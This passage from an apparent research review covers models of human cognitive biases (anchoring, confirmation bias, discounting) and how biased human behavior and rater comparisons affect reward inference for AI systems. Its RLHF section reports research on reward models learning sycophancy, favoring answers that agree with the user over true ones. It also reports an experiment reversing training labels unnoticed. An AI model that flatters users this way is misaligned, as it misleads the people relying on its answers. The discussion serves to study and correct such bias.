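Parameters can carry over from one model to another only if the models describe the same kind of thinking. In the anchoring model, people can reach a new guess only by adjusting the last one. In utility-weighted sampling, they recall separate outcomes and favor extreme ones, while in the Bayesian sampler they draw separate samples without favoring any. The noisy-number account has no samples, only an imprecise impression of each amount. If people can recall a new outcome when they consider a gamble, it is not obvious why they can't think of a new temperature, without adjusting their last guess, when they estimate the boiling point of water on Everest.

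A fresh sample may itself be the result of many small steps. If each step removes a tenth of the remaining bias, the starting point has only a 10% weight after 22 steps. One sample in utility-weighted sampling might therefore correspond to about 22 steps in the anchoring model. A conversion like this would make the strong claim testable, because how quickly a person adjusts in an estimation task would limit how many samples the same person could draw in a gambling task.

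Utility-weighted sampling also defines extremity in two ways. It is the distance from the average when a person values a single gamble or learns from experience, and the difference between paired outcomes when a person chooses between described gambles. Suppose two lottery tickets can each win $1,000. Someone valuing one ticket will readily think of the prize, but someone choosing between the tickets will never imagine both winning, because that would make no difference to the choice. Lieder and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by treating the first as a special case of the second, in which the alternative is the average outcome of other actions.

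The switch between them does some explanatory work. People often put a higher price on a risky gamble than on a safe one and then choose the safe one, an inconsistency called preference reversal. Take an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2. With no noise and a reference point of zero, the model's simulated person thinks only of winning when pricing each gamble, and so values them at $1 and $2. When choosing, the same person weights each pair of outcomes by its probability times the difference in payoff. The pairs in which the risky gamble pays more get a total weight of

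$$0.32 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 2 = 0.48$$

The pair in which the safe gamble pays more also gets 0.48, so choices split evenly. With noise, 42% of simulated people reverse their preference, close to the almost 50% of real people who do. But a third of the simulated reversals go in the opposite direction to the usual one, which is rare in people.

One model of a person could contain both notions, but it would need a rule for when each applies. A machine using the model would have to determine whether the person was pricing, choosing or learning.

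### Are people who show one bias more prone to others?

If several biases came from one limit, such as how many mental steps a person can take, people with a tighter limit should tend to show all of them more strongly. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, looked for this pattern among 157 students across eight biases, including anchoring, framing (letting the wording of a choice change the answer), hindsight bias (remembering one's predictions as better than they were) and outcome bias (judging a decision by its result).

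None of the 28 correlations exceeded 0.22. Six were statistically significant, and one of those was negative, meaning that students who were more swayed by framing neglected background probabilities less. A statistical search for common causes produced two factors that together explained only 22% of the variation, although the data were barely suitable for that analysis. Larger samples also show weak correlations. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* measured ten biases in 3,346 people and found them so weakly related that it analyzed each one separately instead of combining them into an index.

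Weak correlations may also come from poor measurement. Researchers usually check a bias score by its internal consistency, which is close to 1 if a person's answers to different questions about the same bias agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In Berthet's first study it ranged from −0.15 for belief bias, the tendency to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, to 0.70 for the neglect of background probabilities. Unreliable scores hide real relationships, roughly according to

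$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Anchoring and framing are the most relevant pair, because resource-rational accounts cover both. Their observed correlation was 0.05, with reliabilities of 0.68 for anchoring and 0.15 for framing. Given these reliabilities and sampling error, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so this study provides almost no evidence on whether the two biases share a cause.

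Better measures did not reveal a common tendency, however. In a second study with 104 people, Berthet raised the reliability of the measures of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias to between 0.74 and 0.85, but the correlations were still between −0.10 and 0.08. For overconfidence and outcome bias, the data are hard to reconcile with a true correlation above about 0.3. Poor measurement therefore cannot fully explain the low correlations for these two biases, though none of the accounts described so far derives either bias from limited computation.

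Researchers could run a more relevant study with existing tasks. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies, lists 41 biases with tasks that give each person a score. Many of those tasks use a single question, so researchers can't check their internal consistency, but most of the available estimates are above 0.70.

Even reliable scores for biases that depend on the same limit might correlate weakly, because the limit can affect some tasks much more than others. In the anchoring simulations, taking 9 steps instead of 5 made a clear difference only for questions with self-generated anchors. If half of a group took 5 steps and the other half took 9, the two halves would differ on those questions but not on questions with given anchors, so scores on the two kinds of question would be nearly uncorrelated. People also differ in what they know about the quantities and in how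 much they care about being accurate.

Psychologists have met the same problem with tasks designed to measure one ability. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one color printed in another and name the ink color. In the flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbors. Both tasks seem to require suppressing a distraction, yet *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* lists published correlations between scores on the two tasks from −0.05 to 0.23. The scores are noisy because they are usually small differences between two conditions, and most bias scores are also differences of this kind.

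A high correlation wouldn't settle the matter either, since people who answer carelessly will look biased on everything. A better test would estimate a person's limit from one task, use a model to predict how much it should affect their behavior in another, and compare that prediction with what they do. Garcia and coauthors have come closest so far. They found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were also more cautious about money, as the noisy-number account predicts. Some evidence also suggests that a single bias is stable across tasks. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain, vicarious pain, and cognitive effort*, people who learned more readily from experiences that confirmed their expectations about pain tended to do the same for mental effort.

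### Does thinking in sequence make biases inevitable?

A proof that every mind that works step by step must be biased would tie several biases together without fitted parameters. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) offers three theorems of this kind about language models that process text from left to right, using earlier words but not later ones to interpret each word. The paper then extends the argument to people, but the theorems don't establish that every mind that works step by step must be biased.

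The first result is supposed to show that early information must have too much influence. One of its assumptions is that the model's output depends on the position of the words, so it is unsurprising that reordering them can change the output. The result also doesn't show whether early or late words have more influence, because Wu and colleagues count any change in output as a bias toward early information, even in a model that relies mostly on the last word.

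According to a supporting lemma, earlier words always receive more attention in total, but its proof leaves out part of the sum, and the lemma fails in a small example. Suppose the second of three words gives 10% of its attention to the first word and 90% to itself, while the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The first word can attend only to itself, so it receives 115% in total, while the second receives 180%.

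The second theorem, on anchoring, gives a minimum amount of information that an answer must carry about an irrelevant anchor. Wu and colleagues estimate this minimum at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats, so the bound cannot hold in general. An estimate that moved away from the anchor would also carry information about it, so carrying information is not enough to show anchoring.

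Averaging the answers over every possible order removes the effects of order completely, but the number of runs grows factorially with the length of the input. According to the third theorem, removing these effects completely always requires that many runs, but a program that first sorted the items alphabetically would give the same answer for every order after a single run.

The experiments with people are more useful than the theorems, but they support the theory less than Wu and colleagues say. In the first experiment, with 289 participants, anchors had more influence when they came before the background information than when they came after it. Wu and colleagues had predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations. They report an effect of 0.52, within that range, but their means and standard deviations imply 0.79. The part of their formula that comes from language models also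 contributes a factor of only about 0.05, so nearly all of the prediction comes from a constant taken from earlier anchoring research on people.

In the second experiment, remembering six digits instead of two strengthened the effect of the anchor's position, which suggests that limited memory contributes to the effect. Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.38 between a person's working memory and the size of this effect. But that correlation requires measuring the effect for each person, which isn't possible here because each participant saw anchors in only one position.

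### What do the accounts leave out?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, favor and remember information that supports what one already believes. It is among the best-known biases, and a model of a person that omitted it would be badly incomplete. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) write that the bias is hard to explain with models that attribute biases to noise or sampling, such as probability theory plus noise and the Bayesian sampler.

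This remark comes from a literature review, and Brody and colleagues did not test it. But the difficulty is clear, because both models pull every estimate toward 50%, whereas a person with confirmation bias holds on to a strong belief too firmly.

Other cognitive limits might explain confirmation bias better. Brody and colleagues mention proposals that repeating an earlier choice is simpler than making a new one and that concentrating on a first hypothesis is more efficient. They also cite evidence that information overload is associated with more confirmation bias. A chain of hypotheses that started from a person's favorite explanation would also tend to stay near it. These ideas could explain why people cling to a view, but they do less to explain why people pick a newspaper that agrees with them.

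Brody and colleagues' own explanation is that an agreeable source can be the most useful one. In their model, a person chooses the source least likely to leave them with the wrong hypothesis. This source is neutral when the person is undecided and leans further toward the favored hypothesis as the person grows more confident. Someone who keeps choosing sources this way also needs very little memory. The model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, which allows for sources whose reports have no joint probability distribution.

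Ordinary probability can give the same advice. Suppose a person is 80% sure that energy prices will rise. A neutral newspaper gets the direction right 70% of the time. If it predicts a fall, the person should still think a rise 63% likely, so reading it never changes the person's mind and leaves a 20% chance of error. Another newspaper leans toward predicting rises. It predicts one 95% of the time when prices are going to rise and 60% of the time when they are going to fall. If even this newspaper predicts a fall, the probability of a rise drops to 33%, and the person should switch. Relying on it reduces the chance of error to

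$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.16$$

This reader has no mental limits. The friendly newspaper is a good choice because of the reader's prior belief and the available sources. This does not make it rational to misread evidence or forget the inconvenient parts. Lieder and Griffiths likewise attribute explanations of confirmation bias and the gambler's fallacy to analyses of people's goals and environments. A complete model of a person would therefore need assumptions about their goals and environment, even if it described their limits well.

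Definition is also a problem, because "confirmation bias" can refer to how people search for, interpret or recall evidence, and these may have different causes. Berthet measured only the search for evidence, by having 102 students choose 8 of 20 questions to find out whether someone had a given personality trait. About 52% of the chosen questions presupposed the trait, compared with the 40% expected from random choice.

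### Can one framework generate many biases?

Some researchers have tried to replace the separate derivations with a general procedure. Lieder's program for discovering heuristics treats thinking as a series of decisions. At each point a person can perform another mental operation, which carries a penalty, or stop and act. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the penalties.

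The same assumptions can produce different strategies. Suppose three closed boxes each contain a gain or a loss of $10 with equal probability. A person may take one box or none, and looking inside a box takes effort worth $1. The best policy is to look in one box at a time and take the first that contains a gain, which is Simon's satisficing. This policy is worth $7 on average. If the gains and losses are only $1, looking is never worth the effort, so the best policy is to leave the boxes alone. The modeler doesn't have to specify either strategy in advance, but does have to specify the operations and how much effort each one takes, and those can differ from task to task.

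The economist Xavier Gabaix proposed a simpler scheme in 2014, in which attention is the only scarce resource. People start from a default assumption about each factor in a decision and adjust for only part of the difference. If ignoring factor $i$ completely would lose $\tfrac12 v_i$, and full attention to any factor costs $\kappa$, a simple version of the model chooses the share of attention $m_i$ that minimizes

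$$\tfrac12 v_i (1-m_i)^2 + \kappa\, m_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\kappa}{v_i}\right)$$

Suppose a car buyer considers the price, the fuel consumption and the color of the seats, with $v$ equal to 10, 2 and 0.5. If $\kappa = 1$, the buyer takes into account 90% of the difference in price and 50% of the difference in fuel consumption, and ignores the seats. If $\kappa = 2$, the buyer takes into account 80% of the difference in price and ignores the rest. Gabaix used this idea to rework much of the textbook theory of consumers and markets, and to explain why people may respond too little to prices that are easy to overlook.

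The parameter $\kappa$ is a good candidate for a limit that stays the same across tasks. Its effects can be uneven, however. In the example, doubling it barely changes the response to price but eliminates the response to fuel consumption. The scheme is less useful for biases that depend on memory or the order of thoughts, such as the effect of mentioning a few examples of a disease.

Meta-learned models go further by learning the procedure itself. The modeler limits how complex a neural network can be and trains it on many related problems until it can solve new ones. Binz and coauthors did this in 2022 for judgments about which of two options is better. The network learned to rely on one clue when it had information about which clue was most predictive, and to weight the clues equally when it had information only about whether each one counted for or against an option. People in three experiments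 behaved largely as the model predicted. Dasgupta and coauthors had used a similar idea in 2020 to explain why people sometimes neglect background probabilities and sometimes neglect new evidence. In these models the choice of training problems replaces many of the modeler's other assumptions, so the accuracy of a prediction depends on how well those problems match a person's experience.

### What do models trained on large sets of choices add?

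Another way to get one model is to collect a lot of behavior and fit whatever predicts it best. In 2021 Peterson and coauthors gathered choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks on them, some free to learn any pattern and others restricted to the form of a particular theory. They tested each network on pairs left out of training. Networks that valued each gamble separately did worse than those that could take the other gamble into account. A readable model came close to the best unrestricted network. It mixes two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. So even within risky choice, a single fixed way of valuing payoffs and weighting probabilities did not describe people best.

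A model that predicts choices on left-out problems from its own dataset may not predict choices elsewhere. Thomas and coauthors reported in 2024 that models trained on Peterson's online data did not predict laboratory choices well, and that models trained on laboratory data had the same trouble with the online choices. The online participants chose clearly inferior gambles more often, and adding extra randomness to a laboratory-trained model removed much of the gap. The networks trained on the large online dataset had therefore partly learned how those participants behaved in that setting.

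Centaur, which Binz and coauthors published in 2025, has a much wider scope. They built it by further training Llama, a language model made by Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, each written out as text. For participants left out of the training, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices they actually made, compared with 57% for cognitive models designed for the individual experiments. It also predicted choices in some experiments with new cover stories or altered structures.

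Critics dispute what this success means. Bowers and coauthors showed that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, so it does not share the human limit that the test measures. Xie and Zhu found that a model could predict many of the choices nearly as well from a participant's earlier answers alone, with no description of the task. People tend to repeat themselves, and a system can use that pattern to predict their choices without representing the reasons for them. Liu and Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always give the same answer, and Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions.

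Despite these criticisms, Centaur is still accurate on familiar kinds of experiment, but they give reason to doubt that it would remain accurate as a model of the person when the task changes. A resource-rational model predicts fewer choices well, but it attributes errors to specific limits and so predicts what should happen when someone has more time, better information or higher stakes.

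## How well does reward inference work with a hand-written catalog of biases?

Reward inference with a bias catalog can account for people's errors without an explanation of why people make them. It needs only a description of each error precise enough to compute with. The main methods come from papers written between 2015 and 2022. Newer work focuses on the comparisons people make to train language models.

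### From a walk past the donut store to a preference

An early catalog comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. It has two entries. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and they may discount the future inconsistently. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this inconsistency, a reward $d$ steps away counts for only part of its full value:

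$$\text{share of value} = \frac{1}{1+kd}$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the bias. With $k = 1$ and time measured in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. A sophisticated person foresees this change of mind and plans around it, while a naive person does not foresee it.

A simplified version of the paper's main example shows how this affects behavior. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to someone and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 18. One donut store is three steps away. The cafe is six steps away, and the route to it passes a second donut store after four steps. With $k = 1$, the nearest donut counts for 2.5 at the start and the meal for 2.6, so a naive person sets off for the cafe. One step before the second store, the donut counts for 5.0 and the meal for 4.5, so the person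 goes in. A sophisticated person would take a longer route that avoids the store.

To infer a preference, the machine uses this model to calculate how probable the observed walk is under each of many combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting and random error. It then applies Bayes' rule to infer all four together.

If the person is naive and $k = 1$, they go to the second donut store only if the meal is worth between 17.5 and 20. If it were worth less, they would have gone to the nearer store, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the second one. A walk that ends with a donut can therefore be evidence that the person slightly prefers the cafe.

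Evans and colleagues also used three walks by the same person. Two ended at a donut store, and one took a detour to the cafe. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as random error. Their model, which includes inconsistent discounting, gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, and a higher one if it assumed that large random errors are unlikely. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe.

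The match is weak evidence, because 54% is hardly different from an even split. (The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. The 95% margin would be about 14 points.) Still, about half the participants did not simply count visits. Another 120 people saw earlier visits to the cafe and then rated explanations of single walks. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. A further 71 people, who had not seen earlier visits, wrote their own explanations. They favored false beliefs (for example, that the walker did not know about the nearer store) and ordinary preferences over temptation. The model's three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same as theirs.

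These experiments compare the model's inferences with people's guesses about a drawing, not with anyone's actual preferences. Evans and colleagues say that a better standard of comparison is a priority for further work.

### What a correctly modeled bias reveals

Checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one, so most later studies simulate the people. Chan, Critch and Dragan did this in *Human irrationality*, starting from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation $s$ to a perfect planner:

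$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

The planner picks the action $a$ with the best average result, counting the immediate reward $r$ and the value of the next situation $s'$, which $\gamma$ discounts slightly. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight imperfect planners:

| Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
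| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Thinks good results, or bad ones, are likelier than they are |
| Prospect bias | Feels gains and losses on a flattened scale, with different weights |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment rather than the total |
| Myopic discounting | Discounts the future too heavily |
| Short horizon | Looks only a few steps ahead |
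| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

In the first experiment, the machine had a correct model of the simulated person's bias, including its strength, and used it to infer which of 64 possible reward functions the person was pursuing in small random environments. With enough data, every bias except the prospect one had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did.

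A perfect planner often acts the same way under different rewards. Suppose a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. The perfect planner heads for the distant reward in both cases. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth 1, so their path shows its value. Random error can also be informative, because a Boltzmann chooser takes the better of two options more often when the difference between them is larger. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, however small the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfect behavior reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann chooser's exact probabilities reveal everything about it.

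A driving simulation with four possible rewards gave a similar result. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged. The three-step drivers' behavior provided 0.70 nats of information about the reward, about enough to narrow four equally likely candidates to two, while the seven-step drivers' behavior provided 0.004 nats.

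This advantage depends on having a roughly right model of the bias. When the machine treated biased planners as Boltzmann choosers, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they have not noticed a large one farther away, and the machine then concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often does much better than the Boltzmann model. Even when the machine got the type slightly wrong, by confusing a short horizon with heavy discounting, its results were still much better than when it assumed Boltzmann noise.

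However, each simulated person had a single bias, and the machine's list contained either that bias or a closely related one. Real people have several biases at once, probably including some that no one has catalogued.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No catalog will describe anyone perfectly, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the human model gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. Both measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

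The pessimistic theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the observed actions, so the difference is negligible over all possible actions but affects every action in the machine's data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's departures from the model would have to coincide with the data.

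The optimistic theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the logarithm of an observed action's probability against the reward parameter $\theta$. The curve must be a single hill that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Then, averaged over possible sets of data,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one and $D$ is the model's average error in the situations the person encounters. The inferred reward is the one at the top of the hill, where the model fits the data best. With plenty of data, it can fit better than the true reward by at most $D$, because that is all the error there is to remove. On a sharply curved hill, a point only slightly below the top must also be close to it.

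Suppose one of two options is better by one unit, and a person picks it 88% of the time. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts 73%, so $D$ is 0.067. A machine that assumes this model infers a difference of two units, a squared error of 1. If the difference cannot exceed two units, $c$ is 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to 1.28. But the log-likelihood curves less as choices become nearly certain, so the limit is looser when larger differences are possible. If the difference could be as large as five units, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to about 20.

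The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve has two hills. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be too loose to help. For false beliefs about where moves lead, they show that $D$ is at most a constant times the size of the false belief. In their simulated mazes, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount of 2% per step, that constant is 100,000.

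The experiments are more reassuring than the theorems. For every bias simulated in mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a craft onto a landing pad, a small error in the human model came with a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers inferred the pad's location using models of the player that ranged from near-perfect to an exact copy of the network. The estimated location was more accurate when the model was closer to the network.

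This test was easy because the reward was a single number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer. An engineer who adds a bias to a catalog doesn't have the right answer to mix in, and may improve the model in one respect while making it worse in another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that squared distance is a poor measure of such errors. Doubling every reward counts as a large error even though it changes no decision, as in the example with two options. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be close together but make opposite actions optimal. Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards by the ranking each gives to the possible ways of behaving. They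 also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and do not establish how often log-concavity holds.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Skalse and Abate consider what could go wrong for any person a description allows, while Hong and colleagues tested only a few plausible biases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, provided that a reward close to the true one would explain the demonstrator's behavior. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, and people who are more random than the machine assumes, since a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward. It does not cover biases that make people seem to want something quite different, which are the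 ones a catalog most needs to correct.

### Can a machine learn the biases instead?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two ways to reduce misspecification, which are adding detail to the human model by hand and learning the model from data. Shah and colleagues tried learning it from data. They had to make assumptions because behavior alone cannot separate what a person wants from the person's errors. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. One version also assumes that the machine knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

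In both versions, a neural network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts the person's moves. When some rewards were known, the network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 simulated demonstrations. The machine then searched for rewards that made the network reproduce another 1,000 demonstrations. When no rewards were known, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the machine then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

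The table shows what share of the best possible reward a perfect planner would get by planning for the inferred rewards. The first four columns of results use the neural network. The last column uses an exact planning calculation that doesn't account for the demonstrator's particular bias.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal | Exact planner |
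|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Boltzmann noise only | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This conclusion rests on the first row, where the demonstrator was optimal and the exact planner scored 98%, while the learned planners scored less than 90%.

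The exact planner's other results complicate that conclusion. It did almost as well for naive discounters, although it made no allowance for their bias, so these mazes were not a demanding test of biased planning. A demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square has shown the machine where that square is. The planner failed badly when demonstrators made random errors that it did not model, and the learned models did far better in those cases.

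The extra assumptions are necessary because a network can learn to predict demonstrators well while learning almost nothing about their rewards. When no rewards were known and the network did not start out imitating a perfect planner, the inferred rewards were worth about 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new mazes. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner and 26% for the exact planner, which had inferred the rewards almost perfectly. These percentages are a rough measure because several moves are often equally good.

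### Biases in the comparisons that train language models

When a system infers a reward from people's comparisons of chatbot answers, those comparisons can also be biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes raters who favor answers that agree with the user over true ones. Raters may do this because they sometimes share the user's misconception. The system can then learn that agreement is good in itself, even if the data include prompts from both sides of an issue.

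A catalog could handle such a bias with one extra term. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that does not, and let $b$ be the strength of the bias:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta(r_A - r_B) - b(g_A - g_B)\big)}$$

If raters pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good, $b$ is about 0.41, and the system can subtract it before estimating the rewards. But the system cannot learn $b$ from the comparisons alone, because raters who really valued agreement would make the same choices. Someone has to measure $b$ separately on questions with known answers, just as Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards.

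Horter and colleagues instead reduce the influence of comparisons that a language model judges to be biased. They tested this on 29 biases, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. After ordinary training, the model gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With their adjustment, it did so 67.6% of the time. The benefit depended on whether the judging model could recognize the bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

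These conditions were favorable because every pair contained one correct answer and one clearly biased one. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong. Their method therefore still needs a list of biases, and real comparisons are not labeled with the bias to look for.

Raters' choices may also be less firm than either approach assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant called an answer specific and accurate even though it said Lucifer was a planet. Because the swaps came after the choice, they do not show that the original choices were wrong, but they suggest that people had little attachment to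 those choices.

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy on the standard check by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would probably not notice. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest answers did far more harm than reversing them on the 30% with the clearest difference. Biases seem likely to matter most in close comparisons, where people have little else to base their choice on.

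Sometimes there may be no preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to surveys in which people who were asked the same political question a few months apart answered almost at random. They argue that raters may also answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot, especially when a question involves values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this does not show which judgment was right. A human model that corrects for bias will still attribute a preference to someone who has none, unless it allows for that possibility.

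### What a catalog has to specify

A catalog's author must decide which biases to include. A list drawn from psychology textbooks would contain anchoring and overconfidence, but probably not the Lunar Lander players' trouble with gravity. A longer list is less likely to omit a bias that matters, but it gives the machine more ways to explain the same behavior. For example, Evans and colleagues' model could attribute a single detour to fear of temptation, a false belief that a noodle shop was open, or random error.

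A longer list also needs more rules for combining entries, like the one for outcomes that are both rare and extreme. Thirty biases form 435 pairs, and experiments have tested few of those pairs together. The order in which biases are applied can also change the prediction. Suppose someone believes a probability is 10%, has just seen an anchor of 90%, and adjusts 60% of the way from the anchor to their belief. Suppose they also pull probabilities toward 50%, as the Bayesian sampler does with eight samples and a prior of strength 1. They will say 43.6% if anchoring comes first and 46.8% if the pull toward 50% comes first.

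Each bias also needs a strength. In the donut example, assuming $k = 0.5$ implies the cafe meal is worth between 16 and 16.7, and assuming $k = 2$ implies between 18.6 and 23.3. The machine gets the order of the preferences right either way, but not how much the person would give up for the meal. Estimating the strength from behavior works better for some biases than for others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook traffic cones, ice and parked cars, and tried to estimate all three tendencies from 125 drives each. Their estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behavior was weak evidence of it.

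When a bias applies may be the hardest thing to specify. Someone trained in statistics may avoid the conjunction fallacy in a problem where most people commit it, which is why Horter and colleagues judge the chosen answer as well as the question. A bias can also vary within one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the conditions under which people rate answers systematically shift their choices, so the strength of a bias measured in one session might be wrong for the next. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks, although their method assumes that the biases stay the same.

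Despite these difficulties, a catalog lets researchers measure and correct each entry separately. They also do not need to settle why a bias exists. Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring, but they can measure how far a given anchor moves people's estimates, and a machine could use that number whichever theory is right. A catalog can also include biases that are not a good use of people's limited resources, as misreading evidence against a favorite view might be. But a measured effect is a reliable guide only in conditions like those in which it was measured. An anchor may move people by a different amount when they are in a hurry than when they answer at leisure.

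## What is gained by inferring rewards with a resource-rational model?

A resource-rational model of anchoring, unlike an entry in a list of biases, explains the size of the effect, so it predicts how the effect will change when people have more time or more to gain.

The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration. Someone sees the number 100 and then names 60 as the most they would pay for an item. If they start at the number they saw and adjust toward what the item is worth to them, the price they name is

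$$\text{price} = (1-m) \times \text{anchor} + m \times \text{value}$$

where $m$ is the relative adjustment. One report fits many combinations, such as a value of 20 with $m = 0.5$ or a value of 50 with $m = 0.8$. Now suppose the same person names 40 after seeing the number 20. Only one combination fits both reports, with $m = 0.75$ and a value of 46.7.

A bias catalog with an entry for anchoring would give the same answer, because this calculation does not depend on why people anchor. The two approaches make different predictions when the stakes rise. If $m$ is fixed, the person would name 60 and 40 again. In the resource-rational model, higher stakes justify more steps of adjustment, and each step removes the same share of the remaining bias. If the person takes twice as many steps, the remaining share falls from 25% to 6.25%, so they would name 50 after seeing 100 and 45 after seeing 20.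 If they are in a hurry and take half as many steps, they would name 73.3 and 33.3.

These predictions introduce another unknown, the time cost. If errors matter four times as much, further steps are worth the time until the remaining bias is a quarter of what it was, which here means doubling the number of steps. The machine can predict this without knowing the time cost, provided that the time cost stays the same, but it has to know how much the stakes really rose. If being right already mattered to the person nine times as much as the original payment, quadrupling the payment raises the total stakes only from 10 to 13. The person should then name 56.9 and 41.5, which is not far from 60 and 40.

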